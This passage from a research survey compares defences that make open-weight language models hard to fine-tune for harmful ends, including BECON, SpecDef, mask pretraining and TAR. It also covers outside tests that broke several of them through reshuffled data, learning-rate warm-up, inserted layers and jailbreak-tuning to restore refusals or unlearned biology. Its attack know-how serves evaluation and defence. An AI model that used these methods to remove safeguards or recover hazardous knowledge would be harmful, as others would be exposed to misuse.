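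Their argument rests on an upper bound on the remaining error, so it has the weakness already described. In the two-weight example, κ is 100, yet training takes a single step if the second weight starts at the right value. Nguyen and colleagues make the same objection. Their method, BECON, still pushes the largest and smallest curvatures apart, using estimates that need little enough compute to be practical for a language model. But it also flattens the harmful loss around the released weights while training the model to refuse, so that an attacker's first steps gain little.

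An experiment that tested the two parts separately suggests that flattening matters more than raising the condition number. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. Afterwards, an automatic check flagged 23.9% of the undefended model's answers to malicious prompts. Raising the condition number alone lowered this to 20.1%, flattening alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

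The defence was less effective when the attacker trained only on harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of answers flagged, with TAR and representation noising for comparison.

| Passes through the attacker's data | TAR | Representation noising | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

An attacker could instead save time by raising the learning rate. With five passes, a rate five times as high raised BECON's figure from 1.0% to 34.3%. The defence also made the model worse for ordinary users. Its score fell by less than a point on MMLU but by about four points on each of two other general tests, and it learned school mathematics slightly less well.

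### Making everything steep

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, tries to stop all training, not just harmful training. It rewrites a few of the model's weight matrices once, before release. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, presented an earlier version and described the result as a global lock.

1. Pick a weight matrix W and factor it as W = UΣVᵀ. U and Vᵀ only rotate or reflect vectors, and Σ is a diagonal matrix that holds the singular values.
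2. Multiply the largest singular values by a big number, the multiplier. This turns Σ into Σ′ and W into W′ = UΣ′Vᵀ.
3. Insert a new layer C = UΣ(Σ′)⁻¹Uᵀ directly after W′. It shrinks the same directions by the same factor, so CW′ = W.

The smallest case shows how this works. Write a two-by-two matrix as its two rows, separated by a semicolon, and let

W = [2, 0; 0, 1]

Its singular values are 2 and 1. With a multiplier of 1,000 applied to the larger one,

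W′ = [2000, 0; 0, 1] and C = [0.001, 0; 0, 1]

The original matrix turns the input (1, 1) into (2, 1). In the new version, W′ turns it into (2000, 1) and C brings that back to (2, 1), so a user would notice no difference.

Suppose an attacker trains the diagonal entries, with half the squared error as the loss. In the original matrix, changing the 2 to 2.001 moves the first output by 0.001. The same change in C, from 0.001 to 0.002, doubles the first output from 2 to 4. The effect is 2,000 times as large, and curvature grows with its square, from 1 to about 4 million. The learning rate must therefore stay below 2 ÷ 4,000,000, or 0.0000005. At half that rate, correcting 99% of a small error in the *second* output takes about 9 million steps. In the original matrix, one step at a learning rate of 1 would correct the error.

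Very low learning rates cause another problem for the attacker, because computers store each weight with a limited number of digits and a small enough update rounds away to nothing. The attacker must find a rate low enough to keep the model from diverging but high enough to change it. Many language models stop learning at rates below about 0.000001, so Rosati and colleagues suggest starting with a multiplier of 1 million, the reciprocal of that rate, and adjusting it by experiment.

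In a deep network, the link between one matrix and the overall curvature is less direct. The researchers prove that

σ₁(Hessian) ≥ a · σ₁(W′) · c · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

where a and c are singular values of the parts of the calculation on either side of W′, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ measure how well the directions stretched by each part line up. If they are at right angles, a cosine is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, which is one reason to change several singular values in several layers. In small three-layer test networks, raising the largest singular value of one matrix from 1 to 1,000 raised the average steepest curvature from about 1.5 to 580.

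### SpecDef on Llama and GPT-OSS

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, with the 25 largest singular values enlarged in each of five randomly chosen matrices. In one attack, the researchers took a version that had unlearned hazardous biology and fine-tuned it on WMDP-Bio questions. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on harmful answers. They tried five learning rates and ran each attack three times. A run ended when the model passed 60% on the attacker's measure or when its perplexity on ordinary text (how badly it predicts that text) had doubled. They counted a doubling as divergence and a success for the defence.

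| Multiplier | Relearning biology | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | Passed 60% in 26 to 120 steps | Passed 60% in 40 to 293 steps |
| 1,000 | Every run diverged at four rates, some at the lowest | Some runs diverged at every rate |
| 2,500 | Every run diverged | Some runs diverged at every rate |
| 10,000 | Every run diverged | Every run diverged at the highest rate, some at the others |
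| 1,000,000 | Every run diverged | Every run diverged |

The multiplier that stopped every attack was 2,500 for biology and between 10,000 and 1 million for harmful fine-tuning. Most runs that diverged did so within about 20 steps. The defence worked about as well on a Llama model that had never unlearned the biology, so it doesn't depend on the attacker starting far from the goal.

GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights. Low-rank fine-tuning on harmful answers got past its safeguards in 193 to 580 steps. With a multiplier of 1,000, some runs still did not diverge at two of the three learning rates, but with a multiplier of 10,000, every run had diverged after 10 steps.

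Ordinary performance barely changed. Even with a multiplier of 1 billion, scores on MMLU and three other general tests moved by no more than a point, and some went up. TAR gave much weaker protection and reduced general ability far more.

An attacker might try to handle steep surfaces with an optimiser that measures curvature and adjusts for it. The researchers tested three on the biology attack. Sophia diverged in every run at a multiplier of 1,000 and AdaHessian at 10,000. Muon, the most successful, did not fail until 100,000. According to the theory, these optimisers correct for steepness, but SpecDef can also make the steepness change rapidly from place to place, so the correction is soon out of date. In a toy problem small enough to calculate the whole Hessian, the best learning rate for Adam fell from 0.01 to 0.0000001, and accuracy fell from 81% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

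A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. With Muon at its highest learning rate, the undefended model took 316 steps to relearn the biology, while a multiplier of 1,000 cut this to 140. The multiplier makes the slopes larger, so training goes faster as long as it doesn't diverge. The researchers also used this effect to attack older defences. With a multiplier of only 10, a model protected by representation noising passed 60% in about 26 steps, at a learning rate where it had previously stayed below that level for all 510 steps.

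The language-model tests also stop at a learning rate of 0.000001, because lower rates taught the undefended model too little in 510 steps. An image experiment shows why a patient attacker might go lower. Researchers had removed Van Gogh's style from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the attack tried to restore it. With a multiplier of 10,000 and a learning rate of 0.0001, one measure of resemblance to Van Gogh images was 44% lower than without the defence. At a rate of 0.000001, the same multiplier gave no protection. Only a multiplier of at least 1 million gave clear protection at every rate tested. Developers may therefore need a larger multiplier than the Llama figures suggest.

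The larger drawback is that SpecDef blocks everyone from fine-tuning the model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) lists conditions for a good defence, including that the model should still learn harmless tasks in about the usual number of steps. SpecDef fails that condition by design. A clinic that downloaded the model could use it but not adapt it to its own appointment notes.

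### Undoing it by adding layers

In the published version of SpecDef, nothing separates W′ from C, so anyone can recover W by multiplying them together. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but didn't try to disguise the extra layers, because they had found a more general attack that disguise would not prevent.

Let n be the number of weight matrices in the network, M the largest singular value among them, and k any whole number above 1. Their theorem states that an attacker can reduce the largest singular value from M to the k-th root of M, without changing the model's outputs, by inserting at most (k − 1)n linear layers.

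The attacker can use SpecDef's own method against the defender by adding layers. One extra layer lets them split a stretch by a factor of M into a stretch by r followed by a stretch by M/r. The larger of the two is smallest when both equal √M. With k − 1 extra layers, the attacker can split the stretch into k pieces, each stretching by the k-th root of M.

If M = 1,000,000 and k = 3, the attacker replaces each matrix with a chain of three that each stretch their input by a factor of at most 100, since 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000. This adds two layers per matrix, or at most 64 for a network with 32 matrices. If the defender raises M a millionfold, to 10¹², the attacker can still keep each factor to at most 100 with k = 6, which adds five layers per matrix instead of two. The number of added layers therefore grows only with the logarithm of M.

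Like the step bounds, the theorem gives a sufficient condition. That is the useful kind here, because a single attack that works shows that a defence can fail.

A companion theorem determines which defences this covers. It assumes that the training data has a maximum size and that the functions between layers have small slopes and curvatures. The data and these functions can then add only a limited amount of curvature, so a defender who wants unlimited curvature has to get it from the weight matrices, where the attacker can split it up. The proof is for simple feed-forward networks, but the researchers argue that it extends to modern language models under mild further assumptions and that only a very unusual design would escape it.

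They also write that the attack applies to *any* method that maximises the time needed for harmful training, but the theorem doesn't show that much. Filtering doesn't work by raising curvature, and neither do TAR or representation noising, which produced models whose weight matrices had ordinary singular values. The theorem also does not settle whether flattening the harmful loss, as BECON does, has a similar limit. Nguyen and colleagues suspect it might, because BECON, TAR and representation noising all reached about the same harmful score under the strongest attacks.

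To check the theorem, Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to one layer of the Llama model that had unlearned biology. They then applied it to more layers and repeated the relearning attack, which took 80 steps on the undefended model.

| Layers added by the attacker | Multiplier 100,000 | Multiplier 1 million | Multiplier 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
| 1 | 62% after 130 steps | Diverged | Diverged |
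| 2 | 61% after 80 steps | 60% after 100 steps | Diverged |
| 3 | 61% after 30 steps | 61% after 30 steps | 61% after 30 steps |

The results fit the theory closely. The attack worked whenever the relevant root of the multiplier was about 316 or less, and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more. When the defender made the multiplier 10,000 times larger, the attacker needed two more layers.

Protecting every layer makes the attack take more memory and time, because moderate stretches in many layers compound. The researchers did this with SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million weights. The defence more than doubled the model's size. To undo it, the attacker had to enlarge the defended model by a further factor of about 4 at a multiplier of 100,000, 6 at 1 million and 10 at 10 million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

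That might deter a hobbyist who wants to fine-tune a very large model on a single machine. But it changes the cost ratio very little, because a hundred-step attack still takes little compute even when each step takes ten times as much. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the method is useful against accidental changes but offers little protection against well-resourced attackers.

### Keeping part of the training secret

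SpecDef has no key, so a developer can't sell or grant the ability to fine-tune. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes private mask pretraining, which does have a key.

The developer starts with random weights and trains for 500 steps, tracking which weights have the largest gradients. Once the set of weights in the top 70% stops changing, that set becomes the mask. The developer then pretrains only those weights and leaves the other 30% frozen, although the model still uses all of them to compute its answers. Everyone receives the full set of weights on release, but only the developer knows which ones were trained. A customer who is given the mask can fine-tune only the trained weights. Anyone else will also change the frozen weights, even though the rest of the model was trained with them held fixed.

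The developer doesn't need to know what users will try to teach the model. Wang and colleagues call this black-box generality. It is an advantage over defences such as TAR, which need examples of the blocked subject.

Wang and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker than it looks. They assume that the loss curves upwards along the frozen weights, and state that one small step of fine-tuning without the mask will on average worsen the original pretraining loss by at least a constant times α². But their calculation also contains a term proportional to α, which can be positive or negative and outweighs the α² term when α is small. Because the developer never trained the frozen weights, the slope of the loss along them is generally not zero, and adjusting them could well improve the model.

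They tested the method on two small language models. The table shows the average of nine scores on GLUE, a collection of language tests, before and after someone without the mask fine-tuned all the weights.

| Model | Ordinary pretraining, before | After | Masked pretraining, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.1 | 51.2 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) | 38.4 | 68.6 | 42.2 | 59.6 |

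Masking removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning for GPT-2, but TinyLlama, the stronger learner, kept more than half of it, gaining 17 points instead of 30. Three common learning rates and longer training didn't close the gap. A random mask of the same size gave less protection than the selected one. Since both models still gained something from fine-tuning, "hard to fine-tune" would describe them better than "non-fine-tunable".

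Wang and colleagues also report that the mask leaves the model's original abilities intact, but their models had learned too little for the experiment to show much harm. The training run covered about 164 million tokens, less than a three-thousandth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Before fine-tuning, both versions of each model scored about 50% on a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the same as guessing. Freezing 30% of the weights can't do much harm to such a model, but it might do more to a fully trained one.

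Fine-tuning with the mask matched or beat fine-tuning without it on every test, with clear gains on some, but Wang and colleagues say this only partly offsets the damage. A paying customer with the mask would therefore still get a model that is harder to adapt than an ordinary one.

The method's security depends on attackers not working out the mask. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't tell from a single slope whether a weight is trained or frozen, because the two kinds have overlapping ranges of slopes. This assumes the attacker doesn't know how large the mask is or how masking affects slopes, but the paper describes both. They ran no attack to test the claim. In their own data, the slopes closest to zero belong mostly to frozen weights, which could help an attacker. The frozen weights also keep their original random values, so anyone who could reproduce those values could find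 the frozen weights by comparing the original values with the current ones.

An attacker who recovered the whole mask could fine-tune as well as an authorised customer. How much a partly correct mask would help is unknown. The developer also can't change the mask on copies that people have already downloaded, so one leak would open that model for good. (Who benefits from holding such a key is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

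### Other locks

Some locks restrict the use of a model instead of its training. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a lock that makes an image model useless unless the user inserts a secret trigger into each picture. This protects the owner's property, but it doesn't suit a developer who wants to let everyone use the model but only some people change it.

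*Secret Coordinates*, a student project by Choi at MIT, comes closer to that aim. It rearranges a model's internal coordinates without changing its outputs, so that editing should be easy with a key and hard without one. Choi proves such a gap for one kind of edit in a two-layer linear model, which is still far from a method that works on a language model.

Apple has published a lock that makes each training step take more time and memory instead of requiring more steps. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* describes training deep, narrow networks to imitate a model's modules one at a time. Training must store intermediate results from every layer, so the added depth increases memory use. It also slows the backward pass, which computes the weight changes, much more than the forward pass, which produces answers. The paper reports experiments on language models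 in which the lock withstood attackers who knew exactly how it worked.

That is a stronger claim than Rosati and colleagues make for SpecDef. Their limit theorem doesn't contradict it, because the theorem is about curvature, not the compute each step takes. The lock's weak point may be the procedure that creates it. If a developer can train the new modules to imitate the old ones with little compute, an attacker might be able to train ordinary modules to imitate the new ones. The attacker would then need only enough extra compute for that conversion to get around the lock.

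## What happens when outsiders test these defences?

Defences usually do much worse when someone other than their developers tests them. Outside researchers have broken TAR and representation noising by repeating the developers' own attacks with the training text in a different order. Others tried nine kinds of attack on 21 models and got past every model's refusals. Some defences help against weak or accidental attacks. TAR also resists very short attacks, but the TAR models that outsiders tested had lost much of their general ability.

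### Running the same attack again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested the models the developers of TAR and representation noising had released. They used only fine-tuning, the one kind of tampering either team had designed its defence to resist, and started with the developers' own code and settings.

The developers of representation noising had switched off shuffling of the training text, so an attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues began by switching shuffling on and running each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. The developers' reported scores of 0.13 or less were within the range that shuffling produced, but an attacker can keep trying until a run does better.

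The same thing happened with TAR's biology model. Its developers had reported that two attacks of 1,000 steps failed completely and that a third brought the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five different text orders, the best run of each passed 60%. The undefended model scores about 71%. (The developers' corrected claim covers only 500 steps.)

Suppose an attack gets through in one run out of five. A developer who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing the defence hold. An attacker who runs it ten times and tests the model after each run has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting through at least once.

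Qi and colleagues next replaced the fine-tuning program. Both teams of developers had written their own, and a standard public one made the attacks more consistent. With it, the model protected by representation noising became as vulnerable as the undefended one. The original attack code for that defence also mistakenly trained the model to predict padding, the filler that makes all the passages in a batch the same length. This may have weakened the attack. In addition, 75% of the questions in the harmfulness test appeared in the data that the developers had used to train and attack the model.

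In the attacks on TAR that still failed, the model's error jumped in the first few steps because the slopes there were extremely steep. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting large updates broke the model. They therefore used a longer warm-up, a common technique that starts with a tiny learning rate and raises it gradually, and lowered the rate again later in the attack. The jump mostly disappeared, and the attack consistently restored most of the biology score without noticeably more computation. TAR's developers had tried a shorter warm-up, but not this combination.

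### What a low score can hide

A model can retain knowledge that a test fails to detect. TAR's first biology model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, the same as guessing, when it received the bare question and was graded only on which answer letter it gave the highest probability. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format Llama models normally use and let the model reply in sentences. Its score rose above 45%, whether a person or another language model graded the answers. The developers fixed this in their second version, which stayed between 24% and 28% in all four formats Qi and colleagues compared.

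Format also affects the scores of undefended models. The original Llama model scored between 50% and 73% across those four formats, with no change to its weights. A report that an attack "restored the score to 60%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which format the tester used.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether harmless training would restore the blocked abilities. Fine-tuning on 100 selected harmless examples largely restored the harmful answers that representation noising had suppressed. Fine-tuning TAR's second model on text it was supposed to remember also largely restored its biology score, so both defences had hidden much of what their developers meant to remove.

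A model can also score low after an attack because it no longer works properly. Qi and colleagues found about the same loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as TAR's developers had, but far greater damage on tasks where the model had to write out an answer. The table compares the original model with TAR's second biology model.

| Test | Original (%) | TAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.0 |
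| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests fully answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

Many of the failed answers were nonsense. The model also often wrote gibberish in reply to basic biology questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it complied with harmful requests on other subjects more often than before.

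Durability is hard to measure because it is a claim about every fine-tuning run anyone might try, and a tester can try only a few. The results also depend on choices that look unimportant. When an attack fails, the tester has to rule out bad luck and programming errors separately before concluding that the defence worked.

### Searching for the worst attack

Reporting an average makes the problem worse. An early version of the TAR paper listed 28 attacks on the biology model, and 20 of them were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. Only two used low-rank fine-tuning, so they barely affected the average, even though both the developers and Qi and colleagues found that this method could largely get past the defence.

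Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to find the attacker's best result instead. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of attack. Two kinds fine-tuned the model on harmless data and six on harmful data, while the last disturbed the model's internal processing without training it. For each model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, which comes to 360 trials per model. The result for each model was

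worst-case score = the highest H among trials where U ≥ 0.9 · U₀

H is the model's StrongREJECT score after the attack, and U₀ and U are its MMLU-Pro scores before and after the attack.

Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The most damaging attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that include a prompt designed to get past refusals. It averaged 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.82 for plain full fine-tuning and 0.81 for low-rank fine-tuning, so an attacker who knows only the standard methods can do almost as much damage.

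Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence. TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The condition on U doesn't count this damage, because it compares each model's score only with its own score before the attack.

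Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, using the developers' default settings. One, the self-degraded defence, is meant to make a model collapse when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. On two of the models, its average score under malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. In the defence's original experiments, the attacker hadn't tried to keep the model useful. Here, a search with 40 tries per attack found settings that made the model harmful without the collapse. Two other defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9% but still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

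Larger models were no safer after low-rank fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples. Over 30 trials each, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. Neither large model had an added defence, so these results show that ordinary refusal training is just as easy to remove at that size, but not how well TAR or similar methods would work there.

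Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, which lasted at most 64 steps and used data that was only 2% harmful. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer messages without checking them all might accidentally do something similar. The researchers searched for the best settings for two defences and attacked the resulting models. Booster, which trains a model to be less affected by a harmful update, lowered the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama base model. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every combination of model and defence scored at least 0.82.

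All of these results are about refusal, so they don't show how hard it would be to restore knowledge after unlearning or to teach a model a subject it never learned.

### How one learning rate can mislead

Rosati and colleagues compared methods for suppressing knowledge, all on Llama models that had already learned biology. They fine-tuned each model on WMDP-Bio questions, six at a time, until it passed 60% on other questions from the test or had trained for 510 steps. In the table, ELM is short for "erasure of language memory", and NPO and its two variants train a model to treat text about the subject as answers to avoid. The table gives the average number of steps over three runs, or the average final score where the average run didn't pass 60%.

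| Method | Score before attack | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | Not reached (56%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| SimNPO | 34% | Not reached (50%) | 63 | 40 | 30 |
| Representation noising | 33% | Not reached (47%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
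| NPO | 28% | Not reached (51%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 23% | Not reached (44%) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | Not reached (46%) | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached (31%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

(The averages of 300 and 223 each appear to include one run that stopped at 510 steps without reaching 60%.)

Seven of the nine methods withstood 510 steps of fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, so a test at that rate alone would make them look robust. At the highest rate, every method failed within 66 steps. None of these attacks doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text, so they succeeded without ruining the model.

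A higher learning rate doesn't always work faster. The model protected by NPO-SAM took 43 steps at a rate of 0.00001 but 63 at three times that rate. Testers therefore have to try a range of rates for each defence. Reusing the rate that worked best on the undefended model could make some defences look stronger than they are.

TAR still made a difference. The fastest successful attack on it took 66 steps, compared with 10 for the undefended model, although the undefended model also started much closer to 60%.

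As with the filtered model, part of each rise to 60% may come from the model learning how to answer this kind of question. The undefended model started at only 48%, and Qi and colleagues' results show that question format alone can move a similar model's score by more than 20 points.

### What fine-tuning reveals about prompts

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by fine-tuning on biology papers or ordinary encyclopedia text instead of test questions. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn biology, then attacked each model for at most 16 steps with up to 128 examples. For every method that had kept the model useful, the attacks restored more than 30 points on WMDP-Bio. A single step on 64 examples, far too little to teach the subject, restored more than 25 points for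 six of the eight methods.

The quality of the unlearning before an attack was a poor guide to how long it lasted. Che and colleagues rated each method with

unlearning score = [(W₀ − W) − (U₀ − U)] ÷ (W₀ − guessing)

W is the score on WMDP-Bio, U is a combined score for general ability, and a zero marks the original model's values. A method scores 1 if it reduces the WMDP-Bio score to the level of guessing without lowering general ability. Circuit breaking scored 0.96, and ELM scored 0.95. After the most effective tampering attack, the WMDP-Bio scores of the models treated with these methods rose back to 66% and 71%, compared with 70% for the original model before any attack.

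TAR was again the exception, with its biology score rising only from 28% to 36%. But its unlearning score was 0.09, and it scored 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original model. Che and colleagues therefore consider its resistance unremarkable. Their result is compatible with Qi and colleagues' successful attacks, which used 1,000 training steps instead of 16.

Che and colleagues also argue that developers should fine-tune models in this way even if they never intend to release the weights. A company that tests its model with prompts can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so the worst answer the company finds may be much milder than the worst the model could give. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that an untested prompt might also bring out. The researchers compare this to designing a building to carry several times its normal load.

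They tested the idea on 65 models, mostly snapshots taken during unlearning. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks raised the biology score at least as much as the best of five prompt-based attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, then tried a prompt-based attack that most of the research team couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

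The five exceptions mean that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but no guarantee. All 65 models came from the same original model, so the pattern might differ in others. Still, a company that sees a blocked ability return after 16 steps has good reason to doubt that the ability is gone, even if every prompt it tried failed.

### Following the whole attack

A test that measures a model only before and after an attack can't distinguish a defence that failed at step 50 from one that lasted 400 steps. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measured models every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps. At each point t they calculated

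resistance score(t) = (1 − W(t)) × C(t)

W(t) is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model answers correctly, and C(t) is its average score on three tests of general ability. The score at each step of the attack is the product of two parts, one based on W(t) and the other on C(t), so a model gets little credit for being safe at one time and useful at another. The tamper resistance integral is the area under the curve of these scores. The published values work out to the average score over the attack, so they run from 0 to 1.

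TAR came last of 11 models, with 0.145. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no added defence, came first with 0.358. A Llama 3 model protected by latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training, scored 0.321, while an undefended Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 0.316. The 0.005 difference is too small to mean much, since changing the number of passages per step moved one model's result by 0.022.

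The measure works well for detecting defences that make a model useless, but less well for showing how much protection a defence adds. A model that is strong in general subjects and mediocre at biology will score well even with no defence. Comparing each defended model with the same model before the defence was applied would fix this.

The measure also counts some failures as safety. The biology part of TAR's result averaged 0.917, so the model got only about 8% of the questions right, when guessing would get about 25%. TAR's model had probably stopped giving answers that the grader could read, and the formula counted each unreadable answer as safe. The low general score offset the error here.

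Checking every 100 steps is also too infrequent for most of the defences described here. Rosati and colleagues' attacks finished within 66 steps at the highest learning rate, and Che and colleagues' took no more than 16. At the first check after the start, a defence that had lasted 90 steps would look the same as one that had lasted five.

### What a credible claim has to state

Qi and colleagues suggest rating defences the way safes are rated. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover explosives or unlimited time, but a buyer knows exactly what the safe survived.

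A comparable claim about a model might read: "We fine-tuned the model on biology papers in two separate ways, by updating all the weights and by low-rank fine-tuning. For each method, we tried 40 combinations of settings, with five text orders. No run brought the model above 35% on WMDP-Bio within 500 steps, in either of two prompt formats." The developer should report the attacker's best run as well as the average, and explain how the attacker chose the settings. They should also report how well the defended model performed on written tasks before any attack, because a broken model is also hard to fine-tune.

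Qi and colleagues advise developers not to say that a model has "unlearned" something until they have tested the model with other prompt formats and fine-tuned it on unrelated text. A developer who claims protection only against accidental damage can reasonably use milder tests, as long as they state that limit clearly.

Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to run worst-case fine-tuning tests before release and to give auditors full access to the weights. They also want the tests to cover other changes users could make, such as deleting some weights or merging the model with another. They report that current safeguards typically fail against at least one of these changes. Few developers could test every combination, so in practice they will have to say which changes they didn't test if their claims are to be credible.

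Even honest claims about how long a defence lasts can differ widely. According to Hossain and colleagues, a review by Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best defences lasted several hundred in outside tests. The weaker unlearning methods lasted fewer than 16 steps in Che and colleagues' tests.

Part of the gap exists because developers and outsiders measure different things. Developers who report that a defence withstood 5,000 steps are usually giving the length of the longest attack that failed, while outsiders report the length of the shortest attack that succeeded. Both figures can be correct for the same model, but only the outsiders' figure shows how little work an attack needs.

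Outsiders can also study a finished defence before they choose an attack, as Qi and colleagues did when they noticed the jump in TAR's error. Mistakes in a developer's own tests are easy to miss when they make the defence look strong. An attack that fails because of a programming error looks just like one the defence stopped, and a developer who expected the defence to work has little reason to investigate.

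Published tests may somewhat overstate how often defences fail, because a researcher who tries to break a defence and can't has less to publish. But TamperBench reported results for every defence it included, and none held up against full-strength attacks while leaving the model useful.

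## Can a limited model be made more capable without training?

A limited model can be made more capable without training. Models trained without text on hazardous biology answered questions about it almost as well as an unfiltered model when given the relevant text. Most of the limits described so far make it hard to add capabilities by changing a model's weights, but they do little against a user who supplies documents, tools, extra computing time or a second model.

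These routes cost little to set up, but the user pays for them again with every answer, whereas fine-tuning is a single expense. Someone choosing between the two would compare

break-even number of answers = (cost of breaking the limit by training) ÷ (extra cost of each answer without training)

In an invented example earlier, a defence raised the cost of a fine-tuning attack to $5,000. If search and longer prompts add 5 cents to each answer, the attacker can get 100,000 answers before fine-tuning becomes cheaper. Raising the cost of fine-tuning further would not hinder someone who wants a few hundred answers.

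### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions based on 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers used in their fine-tuning attack. An expert was supposed to know each answer without seeing the abstract, while a non-expert was supposed to find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model took the test twice, once from memory (closed-book) and once with the abstract in the prompt (open-book).

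The filtered models scored close to chance in the closed-book test and slightly below the unfiltered model in the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best results may come from combining what a model learned in training with the text it is given.

The design limits how much this result can show. A non-expert could have answered the questions by reading the abstracts. The right passage was also always present, with no misleading or contradictory text around it. O'Brien and colleagues add that when a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably contributes little.

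A limited model can still use knowledge it lacks if someone supplies it in documents, and a company that runs the model on its own servers could even benefit from this weakness. It could leave sensitive knowledge out of the weights, keep it in a separate database and give the model access only when it is serving trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get help that an anonymous user would not. The company couldn't restrict access this way with an open-weight model, because anyone can supply their own documents.

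### What circuit breaking added

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to their filtered models. This method trains small low-rank additions at several layers to keep activations for ordinary text unchanged and to turn activations for text on the blocked subject at right angles to the original ones. Suppose a phrase about viruses used to produce the activations (3, 0) and now produces (0, 3). A later layer that responds to the first number receives 0 instead of 3, so it loses the information that number carried.

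The scrambling happens whenever the model processes text on the subject, including text that a user pastes in. Filtered models with circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, therefore did badly on the open-book test even though the answer was in the prompt.

The two defences also complemented each other in other tests. Filtering alone protected less well than circuit breaking when the prompt included 16 example questions with their answers, but on average it protected better against prompts that a program had optimised to draw out correct answers. Models with both defences resisted the example questions better than models with filtering alone.

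No model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstracts, probably because this attack doesn't require training the missing facts back into the weights, which filtering makes difficult. Fine-tuning quickly reverses circuit breaking, even when the training text has nothing to do with biology, and the model can then process text about biology again. The abstracts supply the facts that filtering kept out of the weights.

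Casper and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to build a defence that resists tampering and also stops a model from using harmful information supplied to it. This looks harder than keeping a model ignorant, because the defence would have to stop the model from understanding a virology paper it is given. To understand the paper, the model relies on its knowledge of English, chemistry and general biology, which the developer wants to keep.

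### Can search replace knowledge?

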